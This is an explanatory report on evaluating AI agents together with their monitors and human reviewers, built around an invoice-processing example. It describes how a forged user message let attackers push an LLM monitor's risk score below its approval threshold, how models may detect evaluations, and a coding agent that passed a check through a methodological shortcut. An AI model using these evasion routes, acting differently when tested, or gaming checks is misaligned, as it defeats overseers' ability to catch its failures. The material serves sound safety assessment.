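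| Nobody can fully verify a machine-learning monitor | Use only verifiable methods, or argue from reliability instead of correctness | Measure how often the email checker is wrong instead of trying to prove it right |
| One cause defeats both the system and its monitor | Use different input data or a separate computer, or justify the remaining dependence | Compare payments with the supplier's monthly statement |
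| Known misses undermine confidence in the monitor | Improve it, or test more to learn its limits | List the swapped dates that the 45-day limit lets through |
| The monitor goes out of date | Manage it as part of changes to the system and its surroundings | Review the 45-day limit if suppliers switch from post to email |

The list reflects expert judgement, so it does not show how often each problem occurs. Some of the remedies reduce the work of evaluation, and others add to it. Simplifying a check leaves less to assess, whereas an alert for slow checks is itself a monitor and would give the invoice system an eighth component. A separate computer helps against shared failures, but someone then has to test the connection between the two machines.

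Much of this work must be repeated after each update. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that any change to a model requires recalibrating a threshold on its learned confidence, which may be impractical in some applications. Suppose the company retrains its document sorter every month. To stay within a 5% false-alarm limit with 95% confidence, it needs at least 59 fresh, independent normal documents each time, or 708 a year, and a clerk has to confirm that they are normal. If the company also wants to show after each update that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures, the monitor has to catch all of 300 seeded faults each month, or 3,600 a year.

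The account check has no threshold, so retraining the sorter doesn't affect it. The assessor only has to confirm that every payment still passes through it. Payments could bypass the check if, for example, a new version of the agent sent them to the bank in a single file instead of one at a time. The 45-day limit depends on how suppliers send their invoices, so the company may have to revise it even when its own software has not changed.

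Updates can also invalidate human decisions. Under Zabolotnii's scheme, an approval applies only to the versions of the rules, component, input and output that the reviewer saw. If a manager approves a payment and the company updates the agent before the money goes out, the approval lapses. This prevents a new version from acting on permission given to an old one, but an update at a busy time could send a hundred payments back for approval.

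### When monitors do harm

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, an indicator light in the control room showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators believed the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. An emergency system automatically started pumping in water. But the operators judged the amount of water by its level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure, and feared the system was filling up. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the core uncovered. The Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even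 with the valve stuck open.

Other instruments made the situation harder to understand. Williams and Yampolskiy point to two pressure gauges that gave conflicting readings. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

The instruments were one cause among several, as the Commission also found that the operators' training was deficient, that some procedures were inadequate and that the authorities had ignored warnings from a similar incident at another plant. Removing the indicator light would not have helped much, because the operators needed to know the valve's position. The light was dangerous because it showed the command sent to the valve, and the operators took that for the valve's actual position. The invoice company could make the same mistake if its log recorded "payment held" as soon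 as a monitor sent the order to hold. The assessor should check with the bank whether the money stayed in the account.

A monitor can do harm even when it follows its rule exactly, as when a check blanked the pilots' displays on American Airlines Flight 903. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how attackers can exploit this with inputs designed to push a confidence measure out of its permitted range, which forces the system to slow down or stop. If the invoice company aborts its payments after 200 documents without a credit note, anyone can stop the payments by sending it 200 ordinary invoices in a row.

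Attackers may also be able to keep an alarm from sounding. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment in which a language model rated the danger of an agent's tool calls out of 10, and any call rated 3 or higher needed a person's approval. When the developers attacked their own system by inserting a forged user message, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below 3, so the call no longer needed approval. The monitor was vulnerable because it read text that the attacker could write. The account check is harder to fool because it compares two numbers and ignores the rest of the conversation.

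Adding more monitors and letting them vote brings further risks. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running several AI models in parallel and acting only on what enough of them agree on. The system needs 3f + 1 models, of which 2f + 1 must agree, to tolerate f faulty models that may behave in any way, including sending different answers to different models. For one faulty model, that means four models and three matching votes. Any two groups of three share at least two models, at least one of which is sound, so the groups can't settle on different answers. With three models and two matching votes, two groups might share only the faulty model, which could vote for a different answer in each.

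deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that their approach takes four times the computing power and that the voting logic can have bugs of its own. For example, three models might read the same date correctly but write it as "9 April 2026", "09/04/2026" and "2026-04-09". A program that compares the text would find no agreement and hold every invoice. The models can also fall out of step, so that one votes on the previous invoice. The designers have to test all these cases. Using a single monitor avoids them, but then nothing backs it up if it fails.

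Voting can also suppress a correct warning. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a car's five modules recognise an object on the road as a plastic bag and the fifth mistakes it for a person, so the vote prevents unnecessary braking. If the object were a person and only the fifth module had recognised it, the same vote would keep the car moving. deVadoss and Artzt discuss this trade-off and suggest different voting thresholds for different actions. They present a design and do not measure how often voting helps or harms.

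### Running costs

Monitors take time to run. *In-The-Field Monitoring of Functional Calls* (Cornejo, Briola and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a monitor slowed four desktop programs: Notepad++, Paint.NET, VLC Media Player and Adobe Reader. The monitor recorded every function call, which is each time one piece of the program's code starts another. Automated scripts carried out ordinary tasks, such as opening a file or rotating an image, with and without the monitor.

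| Extra time per operation | Share of operations |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 65.7% |
| 10% to 30% | 8.5% |
| 30% to 80% | 12.0% |
| More than 80% | 13.8% |

A percentage doesn't show whether anybody would notice the delay, so Cornejo and colleagues used published limits on how long people expect to wait, from a tenth of a second for opening a menu to several seconds for a large computation. By this measure, fewer than 20% of operations became noticeably slow, and slowdowns of up to 30% did little harm. The effect varied widely between programs. In Paint.NET, all 25 operations that should have finished within half a second became too slow. When 22 students and staff from a computer science department watched recordings of some operations, they mostly agreed with the classification but were more tolerant of delays in quick operations.

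Recording every function call is an unusually heavy form of monitoring, and the study did not include the time needed to analyse the records. For an AI agent, the overhead depends mainly on the kind of check. If the agent takes ten seconds to process an invoice, a 50-millisecond database lookup adds 0.5% to that time, while a five-second check by a second language model adds 50%. The count check that Dip and colleagues built triples the number of queries to the agent's data source.

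Small delays can add up to a failure. If a monitor adds ten seconds to each of 600 invoices and the system processes them one by one, the last invoice is ready 100 minutes later. It may then miss the bank's deadline, so that the supplier is paid a day late even though the monitor found nothing wrong.

### Who monitors the monitor?

If the company added a second monitor to check the first, the second would need checking too. No number of monitors is enough if each one deserves trust only after another has verified it.

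Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a mathematical form of this argument. It concerns general systems that can carry out any computation and can rewrite their own programs. The argument has four steps:

1. No algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which applies to any property of what a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do. For the same reason, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a safe system will stay safe after it next rewrites itself.
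2. A supervisor could inspect only part of the system's behaviour. But the system might then change only in the part that the supervisor doesn't inspect, and the verdict would stay the same.
3. A supervisor that covers all the behaviour must be able to represent everything the system can do, so it must itself be a general system.
4. That supervisor is subject to step 1, and so is any supervisor placed above it. A finite tower of supervisors therefore has an unverified one at the top, and an infinite tower has no verified level at all.

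Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to support the same conclusion. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, describes it as the principle that a control system must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls for safety guarantees to be possible. For instance, a thermostat that can only switch on the heating cannot keep a room comfortable in summer. Song and colleagues expect the law to limit human oversight too, since people think slowly and have limited attention.

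A monitor can check each action without judging everything the system might do. It may be impossible to determine in advance whether the invoice agent will ever try to pay the wrong account, but checking the account number in a request against the supplier records takes one comparison. If every payment has to pass this check and the records are correct, no money reaches an unlisted account, however complex the agent is. An engineer can also read the check's code in a few minutes, which nobody can do with a language model.

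Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about towers of supervisors does not rule this out, because it assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, and the account check does not rewrite itself. Step 3 also goes too far, because a program can be capable of any computation without being generally intelligent. Ordinary programming languages have that capability. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether a single fixed, finite system is safe, though the search may take impossibly long. He also discusses surrounding an agent with a rigid monitor written in a restricted language, which takes away some of the agent's freedom.

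Ashby's law doesn't rule out such a simple check either, because the number of responses a controller needs depends on what it has to control. The check needs only two responses, pay and hold, to keep money out of unlisted accounts. Because it is so simple, its decisions are crude. For example, it holds a legitimate payment to a supplier that has just changed banks.

Engineers already design systems this way. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes one for telecommunications. If the monitor detects a violation, a switch hands control to a trusted system, as in the failsafe design that Rife and colleagues proposed for aircraft, but here the AI gets control back when it recovers. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) likewise recommends placing the safety protections in a simpler system, to make it easier to justify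 the use of machine learning. Under this approach, assessors would do part of their work during operation instead of during design. They would still have to examine the monitor, the switch and the trusted system, but these can all be conventional software.

The reply works only for properties that somebody has identified and can state exactly. Zabolotnii had a language model from another company write 124 further cases without seeing his checks. Of the 79 faults in these cases, 35 went undetected, and the tuned weighted sum did no better than the strict rule. No way of combining alarms can help when no detector exists for the fault. The result shows how much a set of sound checks can leave uncovered, though 35 out of 79 is not an estimate of the rate in practice, because a model invented the cases.

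The regress remains a problem for the company's refusal emails, because the language model that checks them is about as hard to verify as the agent. Zabolotnii's solution is to let learned monitors reduce an agent's authority but never extend it. The email checker could then delay a good email, but it could not release a payment that the account check had stopped. The company can also estimate the checker's error rate by having a person review a random sample of its verdicts. This estimate is not a proof, but the company has nothing better for the agent itself.

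The chain of monitors for the account check can end with a clerk. Each morning, the company could submit a test invoice with a wrong account number, and the clerk could confirm that the system held the payment. This would reveal if the check had stopped running, as Wu's watchdog had, and the clerk can see the result without another monitor.

### What the assessor gains

A monitor's records can show an assessor what happened during an unexpected failure. At Three Mile Island, much of the evidence came from a data recorder that regulators did not require. The reactor's manufacturer had installed it temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed it. Its records survived, while the alarm printer jammed and lost valuable information. Song and colleagues give a similar reason for monitoring AI systems, which is that the records help investigators write incident reports.

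Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests. Better tests may not remove this doubt, but records from real use are less open to it. Developers can also turn the failures in these records into new tests for the next version.

Records from several points in the system show where a fault lies. Suppose an audit finds 12 invoices that the company paid on the wrong day. If the company recorded only the payments, the assessor has to rerun the invoices through all four components, and the language model may act differently the second time. If the company also logged what each component passed to the next, the log may show that the reader garbled 2 of the dates, the parser swapped 9, and the language model received the last one correctly but changed it. The company then knows that repairing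 the parser would have prevented three-quarters of the errors.

The log should also record which version of each component was running. Zabolotnii's scheme stores this with every decision, along with the result of each check, the reason for the decision and the name of any reviewer. A missing record counts as a failure of the system, because an assessor could not reconstruct what happened. With such a log, the company can tell whether the 9 swapped dates all came from one version of the parser.

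Designers can go further and divide a system so that monitors can observe everything that passes between its parts. Song and colleagues recommend research on splitting an AI system into subsystems with narrow tasks and no direct knowledge of one another. However, they say few experiments have tested how well people can control such systems.

A well-placed monitor can reduce the number of interactions an assessor has to consider. Without the account check, an assessor who wants to know whether money can reach an unlisted account has to consider how the reader, parser, model and payment tool might combine to send it there. The check lets the assessor concentrate on the check itself, the payment tool and the supplier records, and on confirming that no payment can bypass them. The assessor still has to examine the other components to answer other questions, such as whether the agent pays the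 right amount.

The evidence is also incomplete if the company keeps detailed records only when an alarm sounds. The assessor could study the false alarms and the failures that the monitor caught, but not the failures it missed. To estimate how many it missed, the company has to keep full records for a random sample of the other invoices and have a clerk check them.

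## What more alarms and indicators do to human judgement

Most monitors leave the final decision to a person. A clerk checking a random sample of invoices can choose how many to read, but one answering alarms has to deal with however many arrive. Nearly all of those alarms may be false, even when the monitor is accurate.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose an AI service produces a million outputs a day and 100 of them are faulty. Its monitor catches 90% of the faulty outputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the 999,900 good ones. That makes 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 112 is real.

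If each alarm takes a minute to read, the service needs 21 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Each will see 480 alarms a day, of which about four are real failures. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time but would miss every real failure.

The service could add a second monitor with the same error rates. Assume the two are independent among faulty outputs and among good ones, so that within each group an alarm from one doesn't change the chance of an alarm from the other. The operator can then raise an alarm when either monitor fires, or only when both do.

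| Arrangement | Failures caught, out of 100 | False alarms per day | Real alarms | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 | 168 hours |
| Two monitors, either fires | 99 | 19,898 | 1 in 202 | 333 hours |
| Two monitors, both fire | 81 | 100 | 1 in 2.2 | 3 hours |

With two monitors, raising an alarm when either one fires catches nine more failures than a single monitor does, but adds 1,100 false alarms for each additional failure caught. Requiring both to fire misses nine more failures than a single monitor does, but saves 165 hours of reading a day. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure does.

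The reduction in false alarms also depends on the monitors being independent. Two monitors may well react to the same harmless oddities, such as an unusual layout. If half of each monitor's false alarms fall on the same outputs, requiring both to flag an output leaves about 5,000 false alarms a day instead of 100. The operator should measure this overlap on normal traffic before relying on the last row of the table.

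Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they judge 95% of real alarms and 95% of false alarms correctly. With one monitor, they uphold about 86 of the 90 real alarms but also about 500 false ones, so roughly six in seven of the outputs they block are fine. If both monitors have to fire, they uphold 77 real alarms and 5 false ones.

### Reviewers who tire or hurry

A reviewer probably won't stay 95% accurate all day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. It also cites two older findings, that people tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and that they agree with a suggestion more readily if they see it before forming their own view. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise the skills they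 need when it fails, an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on decades of research into automation, but it doesn't give a rate at which people who review AI alarms get worse at it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both run agents, have named approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking for human approval. Both companies have a close view of the problem, but their testimony isn't a measurement either.

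Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the problem with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. A program scored the risk of each action and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first few reviews, then its accuracy fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

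| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds, because harmless actions used up the attention that dangerous ones needed. This follows from the severe fatigue that Turan assumed. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches only one in five dangerous actions after 65 reviews, and never recovers. The set also contained a far higher share of dangerous actions than ordinary traffic would. The percentages are therefore no guide to staffing, but an operator can't assume that more review is always safer. As far as Turan knows, a study of real reviewers would produce the first measured fatigue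 curve for this kind of work.

People's behaviour while overseeing an agent is also hard to interpret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. They may be saving their attention for the moments that need it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI tools described doing this deliberately. They checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time, uninterested in the task or confident in the AI. But some also described paying less attention without noticing at the time. No single behaviour reliably separated good oversight from bad, so a log of how fast a clerk clicks "approve" won't show whether the clerk is still reading.

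### Experiments on complex choices

An assessor who judges a whole system faces a related difficulty. The assessor has to reach one conclusion, perhaps from a page of good and bad indicators rather than thousands of alarms. Psychologists have studied how well people do comparable tasks.

In *Task Complexity and Older Adults' Decision-Making Competence*, Finucane, Mertz and colleagues (2005) compared younger and older adults on simple and complex decisions about health, finance and nutrition. Participants misunderstood the information more often and made less consistent decisions if they were older or if the task was more complex. The researchers also report that social circumstances, health, basic cognitive skills and attitudes could explain much of the difference between the age groups.

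This was a psychology experiment on older and younger adults. It did not test software or monitors, so applying its findings to people who assess AI is an inference.

The tasks resemble an assessor's work in one respect, since people had to read tables and combine the entries. *Internet use and decision making in community-based older adults* used an adapted version with 12 questions, half simple and half complex, about tables of health plans and mutual funds. In one simple question, people saw three health plans with their premiums, customer service and other features, and had to pick the plan that was not below average on two of those features.

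*Influences of Complexity on Decision Making in Young and Older Adults* (Badham and Hamilton, 2020) gives more detail on this experiment and an earlier one, reported in *Aging and decision-making competence* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2002). Older adults fell furthest behind when they had to process the information before choosing, for example by weighing percentages against one another. They were also less consistent than younger adults when the same information was arranged differently, such as ordered or unordered. But in the 2005 experiment, adding more information did not by itself widen the gap between the age groups. This suggests that an assessor may find combining five monitors' error rates harder than being shown all five, and that sorting the same alarms by time or by severity could change the verdict.

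A larger follow-up, *Developing a tool for measuring the decision-making competence of older adults* (2010), tested 205 people aged 25 to 45, 208 aged 65 to 74 and 198 aged 75 to 97 on the same three subjects. The youngest group did best and the oldest worst. Numeracy also helped to explain the differences. The follow-up still called for research into whether performance on such tasks reflects real-life decisions.

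Most assessors are of working age, so complexity matters more here than age, and a company gains more from making the task easier than from worrying about how old its assessors are. *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task* found that harder choices lowered performance, with no sign that the drop depended on age. The age gap may be partly a difference between generations. *Decision-making Competence in Older Adults* (del Missier, Hansson and colleagues, 2020) followed people aged 60 to 85 for five years and found no decline in their ability to apply decision rules and only a small decline in their ability to resist the influence of how a question is framed.

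### When simpler information made choices worse

Badham and Hamilton expected that showing people less information would help them, especially older people. They asked 30 adults aged 19 to 30 and 30 aged 61 to 82 about their preferences, then had them choose between pairs of politicians, foods and medicines. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the person's stated preferences.

| Choice | Stated preferences | Simple version | Complex version | More accurate version |
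|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | How to divide £100 million between education, health and defence | 1 spending area | 3 spending areas | Complex |
| Foods | A ranking of six nutritional properties | 3 properties | 6 properties | No significant difference |
| Medicines | How unpleasant four side effects are | 2 side effects | 4 side effects | Complex |

Overall, people chose more accurately with more information. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Young adults were also more accurate than older adults, but that effect was smaller, at 0.15. Simplifying did not help older adults more than young adults.

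Badham and Hamilton's explanation is that most people seemed to look only for the item they cared about most. If a simple version left that item out, they had little basis for choosing. When Badham and Hamilton dropped the trials without that item and scored the rest on it alone, people chose more accurately with simple versions than with complex ones.

The original scoring probably also exaggerated the harm. In the politician task, the right answer was the candidate whose support for spending was closest to how the participant had divided the money. When the screen showed only one spending area, both age groups tended to pick the candidate who would spend more, a bias that Badham and Hamilton acknowledge.

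A less obvious problem with the medicine task is that its scoring can mark the better medicine as a mistake. The scoring converted each person's ratings into shares that add up to 1, and did the same for each medicine's side effects. It then treated the medicine whose shares differed most from the person's as the right choice. Suppose someone rates pain 4 and nausea 6. Medicine A causes pain in 4 patients out of 10 and nausea in 4, while medicine B causes pain in 2 and nausea in 6. Multiplying the frequencies by the ratings gives 40 for A and 44 for B, so A is better because its total is lower. But the person's shares are 0.4 and 0.6, and B's shares (0.25 and 0.75) are further from them than A's (0.5 and 0.5), so the scoring marks A as a mistake.

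So the experiment is weak evidence that simple information harms people's judgement, and better evidence that removing the item they rely on does. For example, a clerk deciding whether a bank account is genuine might rely on the account number in the supplier's record, so a screen that replaced that number with the words "high risk" would be simpler but less useful.

### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

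Fieldwork shows how hard it can be to find the decisive item in an agent's records. For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where a team tests coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The team sets a task, lets the agent finish, and examines the output and the logs.

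In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent reached its answer. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

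But reading everything is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer it. Reading them at 240 words a minute takes half an hour. If reviewers had to read a log that long for each of the 10,089 daily alarms in the example above, the service would need about 630 reviewers instead of 21.

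The laboratory's lead researcher had a quicker check for some faults. For another task, which was to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or swinging, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something has already gone wrong, and anyone who knows how flies walk can see it in seconds.

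The same plots can look right when the labels are wrong. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the curves keep their shape. A person would have trouble spotting such a small shift, but a program could easily confirm that two files number their frames the same way. It makes sense to give people the checks that need subject knowledge and leave exact comparisons to software.

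Passi and Singh conclude that builders should aim for "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, showing only the few cues that let a person recognise a failure in time to act. They recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. They also want organisations to give overseers enough time, training and authority, including the authority to stop an agent. These recommendations fit the cases well, but the fieldwork did not test them. It followed a team whose job was to look for mistakes, and Passi and Singh do not report how many the team missed. An accounts clerk with other work to do would probably miss more.

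### Displaying and ranking alarms

The operator can start from the number of alarms people have time to read properly. If people can read 500 alarms a day at the service with a million outputs, and the operator still wants to catch 90 failures, it can allow about 410 false alarms, a rate of 0.04% instead of 1%. Raising the monitor's threshold to reach that rate would also make it miss more failures, so the operator may need a better monitor or a second one.

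With two independent monitors, the order in which people read the alarms matters a lot. The 181 alarms that both monitors raise contain 81 of the failures. The other 19,816 contain only 18, or one in 1,100. Reviewers could read all 181 in about three hours and then read a random sample of the rest. The sample would catch few failures, but over several weeks it would show whether the proportion of real failures among them was growing.

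An unlikely failure can be more urgent than a likely one. Suppose the invoice company has one alarm with a 45% chance of being right, on a payment of €200, and another with a 1% chance, on a payment of €50,000. The expected losses are €90 and €500, so the clerk should read the second alarm first if the money would be hard to recover. The company has to estimate these chances by counting how often past alarms of each kind were real, because a monitor's raw score is often not a probability. Someone should also check what reaches the top of the list. In the audit trial by Boston and colleagues, it was mostly harmless hidden files.

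Repeated alarms with one cause should appear as one entry with a count. In the same trial, an engineer would have learned more from one line reading "10,000 documents failed the same check" than from 10,000 separate lines, and could have read it in seconds. But a group can hide an unrelated failure that sets off the same check, so the reviewer should open a few of the grouped alarms at random.

For each alarm, the clerk needs to see the evidence and the expectation side by side. For a suspect date, that means the image of the printed date, the date the parser produced and the day the invoice arrived. The display can also combine some of this information, for example by showing that the invoice appears to be 72 days old, so the clerk doesn't have to subtract the dates.

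Colour and layout may help, though the evidence is thin. In *Effects of Information Visualization on Older Adults' Decision-Making Performance*, 23 people aged 66 to 80 chose between insurance plans. Those who used a coloured visual display averaged 8.13 for accuracy, against 7.00 for those who used a table. The reported p-value of 0.03 appears to be one-sided, and the usual two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.06. Question difficulty made a bigger difference, as accuracy averaged 8.87 on easy questions and 6.30 on hard ones. A company with a limited budget should probably simplify the clerk's question before it redesigns the screen.

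Because people lean towards a suggestion they have already seen, the company could sometimes hide the agent's answer until the clerk has read the invoice and typed in the date. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it suits a sample of cases or the largest payments.

The company can measure whether its clerks are still paying attention by planting errors among the ordinary alarms. Mitchell and colleagues propose this remedy, along with rotating reviewers so that nobody does the job for too long. If a clerk catches all of 60 errors planted over a month, the clerk's miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 5%. The planted errors have to look like real ones, and the payment system must block them even if the clerk approves them. Comparing the first hour of a shift with the last would also show how much the company's own clerks tire, and would give it a reason to shorten the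 shift if the last hour is much worse.

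## Judging a system together with its monitors

Once the invoice company knows how often its agent fails and how often a monitor misses a failure, an assessor can estimate how often the agent fails without anyone noticing. The probability of this joint failure is

P(agent fails) × P(monitor misses the failure, given that the agent has failed)

If the agent fails on one task in 1,000 and the monitor misses 10% of those failures, one task in 10,000 fails unnoticed.

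The second factor is the miss rate on the agent's own failures, which can be much higher than the miss rate on failures in general. Suppose one invoice in ten is hard to read. The agent fails on 1% of the hard invoices and on none of the others, so it still fails on one task in 1,000. The monitor would miss half of the failures on hard invoices and 5.6% of those on easy ones, so it would miss 10% of failures spread evenly over all invoices. But the agent's failures are all on hard invoices, so the monitor misses half of them, and one task in 2,000 fails unnoticed.

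Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two components, A and B:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pA and pB are the average failure rates, and θA and θB are the chances that each component fails on a particular case. The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both. In the invoice example, the product is 0.0001 and the covariance is 0.0004, so the product alone leaves out four-fifths of the unnoticed failures. Assessors seldom know the covariance and can't easily estimate it.

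### What testing the parts saves

By the rule of three, the company needs about 30,000 tasks without an unnoticed failure to show directly that the rate is below one in 10,000. A clerk has to check every task, because an unnoticed failure raises no alarm. At two minutes per task, this takes 1,000 hours.

Testing the agent and the monitor separately takes about 100 hours. If the agent completes 3,000 tasks without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. If the monitor catches all of 30 seeded faults, its miss rate is probably below 10%.

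The combined result is slightly less certain than the direct one. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so the company can be only 90% confident of their product. Littlewood and Rushby call this "multiply the claims and add the doubts". To be 95% confident of the product, the company needs about 3,700 tasks and 36 seeded faults, which is still about an eighth of the work of direct testing.

An agent whose true failure rate is one in 1,000 tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. On average it would fail three times, and with three failures the company would need about 7,750 tasks to support the same limit. The company can still use those failures to test the monitor. Three are too few to estimate its miss rate, but if the monitor misses two, the company should doubt a perfect score on seeded faults.

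The saving depends on the seeded faults being as hard to detect as the agent's real failures. If they are easier, the 30 trials measure the wrong miss rate, and more trials of the same kind won't correct it. An assessor who knows nothing about how the two compare has to assume that the monitor misses every failure. The limit is then one in 1,000, the same as with no monitor.

Repairing the agent can make an old miss rate misleading. Suppose the agent fails ten times in 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses one of the ten. The developers investigate the nine alarms and repair the faults behind eight of them. The agent now fails twice in 10,000 tasks, and the monitor still misses one. The miss rate has risen from 10% to 50%, although the monitor hasn't changed. An assessor who multiplied the new failure rate by the old miss rate would get one unnoticed failure in 50,000 tasks, when the true figure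 is still one in 10,000. After each round of repairs, the company therefore has to choose new seeded faults that resemble the remaining failures.

### A monitor that may be perfect

If the monitor never misses a failure, an assessor doesn't need to know which failures are hard to detect. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. Its target was to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe it has no design faults.

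A component is "perfect" in this sense if it never has a critical failure, however long it operates. Let pA be the probability that the complex component fails on a demand, and let qB be the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ pA × qB

The argument has three steps:

1. Both can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would shut the reactor down.
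2. The assessor assumes the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does. The probability that both fail is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect, and this doesn't change from one demand to the next. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this demand, so the assessor can multiply the two probabilities.

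The third step doesn't work with two failure rates. If B has just failed, the demand is probably hard, so A is more likely to fail too.

The company's check on account numbers is simple enough for this argument to apply. If the agent tries to pay the wrong account once in 1,000 tasks, and there is a 1% chance that the check has a fault that lets such a payment through, the chance of a wrong payment on a given task is at most one in 100,000. To support a 1% miss rate by seeding, the company would need to seed 300 representative faults and see the check catch all of them. It doesn't have to find representative faults if it proves the check correct or reviews all of its few lines of code, because a proof or complete review covers hard and easy invoices alike.

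The 1% is still a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same development process might have produced, and asking what share would have a fault. They consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for well-verified software, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) presents the probability of perfection as a link between proving software correct and estimating a system's reliability. If the final assessment finds even one fault in the simple component, Littlewood and Rushby would have the developers replace the component entirely, because the fault disproves the claim of perfection.

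### Causes that defeat both

The multiplication assumes that the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice the assessor is unsure of them, and the doubts may be linked. If the agent fails a test because someone misunderstood the requirements, for example, the assessor has reason to worry about the monitor too. Littlewood and Rushby cover such shared doubts with a third number, C, the probability of a common cause that is certain to defeat both components:

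P(both fail) ≤ C + pA × qB

In their example, C is one in 100,000, the complex component fails once in 1,000 demands, and the simple one has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect. The limit is 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or two in 100,000. If the developers improved both components to one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the limit would still be about one in 100,000 because of C. British assessors often reject any figure below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, on the grounds that some doubt about the requirements always remains. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, extend the argument to a component that is only "quasi-perfect", but linked doubts remain a difficulty.

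The Airbus A340 that lost engine power on its way to London had a common-cause failure of this kind. A separate component measured the fuel levels and produced a warning when a tank ran low, but the aircraft's warning computer blocked that warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because the control computers had access to more sensors. Wrongly judging one of those computers healthy therefore left the fuel in the wrong tanks and suppressed the warning. The investigators recommended always letting the low-fuel warning through.

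For the invoice company, the obvious common cause is a wrong entry in the supplier records. Suppose a fraudster persuades an employee to change a supplier's account number and then sends an invoice with the new number. The agent pays the fraudster, and the account check approves the payment because the number on the invoice matches the one in the records. If this happens once in 20,000 tasks, no improvement to the agent or the check can bring the rate of unnoticed failures below one in 20,000.

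### The separate risk from needless alarms

A monitor that never misses a failure can still cause harm by raising alarms when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add up both risks for a system with a monitor:

risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × q₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + G × q₂)

The table explains the symbols and gives invented values for the account check.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | Cost of a payment to the wrong account | €5,000 |
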